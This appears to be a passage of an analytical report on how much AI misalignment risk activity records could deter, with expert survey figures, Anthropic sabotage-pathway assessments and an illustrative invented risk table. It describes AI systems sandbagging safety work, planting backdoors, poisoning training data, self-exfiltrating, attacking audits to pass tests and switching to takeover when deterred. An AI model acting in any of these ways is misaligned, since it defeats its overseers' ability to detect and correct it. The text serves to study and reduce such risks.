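In 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, has guessed that a takeover would, in expectation, kill around half of the people now living. Tom Davidson's low estimate for drift would make its share much smaller than in 2020. None of the three has published a matching figure for partial defections or small deviations, so their estimates don't give a breakdown by class either.

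### What one developer assesses

Anthropic comes closer to the right division because it assesses separate pathways by which its models could do harm, but it rates the risk in words instead of numbers. In February 2026 it rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". METR's review of that assessment (2026) lists its eight pathways.

Some pathways are small repeated deviations, such as diffuse sandbagging, where a model quietly does worse than it could across a lot of safety research. Targeted sabotage of a safety project could be a partial defection if people can discover it. Planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of future models are preparations for a later takeover. Self-exfiltration is escape, and a persistent rogue deployment is an early stage of takeover. The last two pathways are sabotaging research at other AI developers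 and sabotaging decisions within major governments.

Only two of the eight pathways, self-exfiltration and the rogue deployment, involve an agent trying to escape its overseers. This does not mean that three quarters of the risk is deterrable, because the pathways may not carry equal risk and Anthropic's concern is with acts that raise the chance of a catastrophe later. A backdoor does most of its damage when a future model uses it, and the model that planted it may be long out of service by then.

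Anthropic (2025) assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in a pilot report. The evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that require long, reliable work without detection, but less so about harms from one-off actions. This difference is expected, because repeated actions give auditors more chances to detect them.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report similarly argues that a misaligned model attempting reversible sabotage would probably try more than once, that monitoring would cover some of its attempts, and that staff would act on at least one. The argument doesn't cover diffuse sandbagging, which is hard to detect. It also depends on the judgment that current models probably can't evade oversight without leaving evidence. If that judgment is wrong, records lose much of their value in the classes where they seem most useful.

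Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in the documentation for Claude Fable 5.1. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Why the experts disagree

Some of the spread in these numbers comes from disagreement about whether people can control AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, while those in the other see it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

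Field asked respondents whether they agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Anyone who agrees should give takeover and escape almost no weight, because on that view principals never lose their reach. Of all respondents, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. If they are right, takeover is not a worry, but deterrence is useless too, because a system without goals has nothing to lose.

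The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. The link might also exist because people who were already worried read more about them.

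The evidence is thin because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents (9 per cent) were safety researchers. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain the 2020 results, since everyone Clarke and colleagues contacted worked on AI safety or governance, and they still disagreed about almost everything.

### An invented estimate

Suppose someone had settled the shares. The benefit of records would be the share of risk in each class, w, times the fraction of it that records deter, d, added up over the classes:

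total = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄.

Risk here means expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. All the inputs in this table are invented to show how the parts combine.

| Class | Share of risk | Fraction deterred | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small repeated deviations | 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| Slow drift | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| Partial defections | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
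| Takeover, escape and irreversible acts | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 19.5 points |

Records would remove about a fifth of the risk. The classes where they work best contribute little to that reduction because they account for little of the risk. Deterring all small deviations would add only 4 percentage points to the total, the same as raising the share of takeover risk that records deter from 5 to 13 per cent.

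How the risk is divided among the classes has only a modest effect on how much of it records remove. As the takeover class's share rises from one third to two thirds, the full range the 2020 survey allows, the reduction in total risk from records falls from 24 to 15 per cent, assuming the other classes keep their relative proportions.

The total depends more on the fraction of each class that records could deter than on the shares. With the shares as in the table, a pessimist might put those fractions at 30, 0, 25 and 0 per cent, for a total of 5.5 per cent. An optimist might put them at 80, 40, 75 and 20 per cent, for a total of 37.5 per cent. Drift accounts for 12 of the 32 percentage points between the two totals, and takeover for 10. Better evidence about whether records can restrain anyone during slow drift would therefore be more useful than another survey of scenarios.

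The table counts only deterrence. If principals also used records to correct drift, and deterrence and correction together prevented half of it instead of a fifth, the total would rise from 19.5 to 28.5 per cent. The table also covers only harm from AI agents that escape human direction. If that is 45 per cent of all AI risk, as in the 2020 survey's rough split, the 19.5 per cent total is only about 9 per cent of the whole.

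### Frequent harms and large ones

Expected loss can rank the classes in the opposite order from incident counts, which are high for cheating by AI agents and zero for takeovers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars in damage. The same panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put this at 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and at 1 and 2 per cent if it progresses slowly.

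A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 5 per cent chance of killing that many means 40 million expected deaths. Even if the smaller event killed a million people, a 62 per cent chance of it would mean 620,000 expected deaths, so the larger catastrophe would account for about 65 times as many. With slow progress, it would still account for about 13 times as many.

The forecasters think the most likely causes of the smaller events are cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Penalties don't deter unintentional errors, and humans would presumably carry out many of the cyberattacks. So even the frequent harms are not mainly the minor deviations that logs deter best.

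### Routes that lead into one another

The table treats the classes as separate, but a takeover may depend on earlier, smaller deviations. Suppose that 30 per cent of the risk in the takeover class depends on agents first sabotaging safety research, and that records deter 60 per cent of this sabotage. Records then remove 18 per cent of the class's risk before anyone attempts a takeover. Together with the 5 per cent deterred at the end, the class contributes about 11 points instead of 2.5 to the total, which rises from 19.5 to 28 per cent. Deterring small deviations might therefore reduce risk by far more than their 10 per cent share suggests.

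Drift can also lead to takeover. One participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues expected society to become too dependent on millions of interacting agents to switch them off.

Anyone who traces these links must avoid counting a catastrophe twice. If drift makes a takeover possible, the loss belongs in only one row of the table. It is probably best to use the row for the final step, and to credit records with whatever they prevent at any earlier step.

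Smaller incidents can also make a catastrophe less likely. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected warning events to bring protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a log that deterred every clumsy early rebellion would also prevent some of those warnings. Removing 5 points of risk from partial defections could therefore add some risk to the takeover row.

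### When deterring one route makes another attractive

The table also assumes that an agent deterred from one harm will behave well, but it might switch to a worse one. Suppose an agent values a year of petty theft at 8, an attempted takeover at 5 and honest work at 4, so it steals. If a better log cuts the value of theft to 2, the agent's best option becomes the takeover, which is a worse outcome than the theft.

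In the invented estimate, records remove 11 points of risk from small deviations and partial defections. Suppose one in ten of the deterred agents attempts takeover instead, and each attempt carries five times the expected loss of the offence it replaces. That adds back half of the 11 points, so the total reduction from records falls from 19.5 to 14 per cent. If each attempt carries ten times the expected loss, all 11 points are added back, and the only remaining reduction is the 8.5 points from drift and takeover.

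Nobody seems to have measured how often AI agents switch in this way. The July attack on Hugging Face is suggestive, because many agents that expected an audit to disqualify a calculated answer then targeted the audit. But those agents wanted to pass a test, and agents with other goals may behave differently.

An agent is likely to switch routes only if both serve the same goal and it is capable of both. An agent that fakes a test result to finish its task sooner would gain nothing from running the world, but one that diverts money to a long-term project of its own might gain a great deal. Deterring the cheating that evaluators see most often is therefore probably safer than its frequency suggests, while deterring theft by an ambitious agent needs more care.

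Principals can also change what the agent switches to once theft is no longer its best option. In the example, the agent would choose honest work over an attempted takeover if honest work were worth 6 instead of 4. It would do the same if access controls cut the value of an attempted takeover from 5 to 3, below the 4 for honest work.
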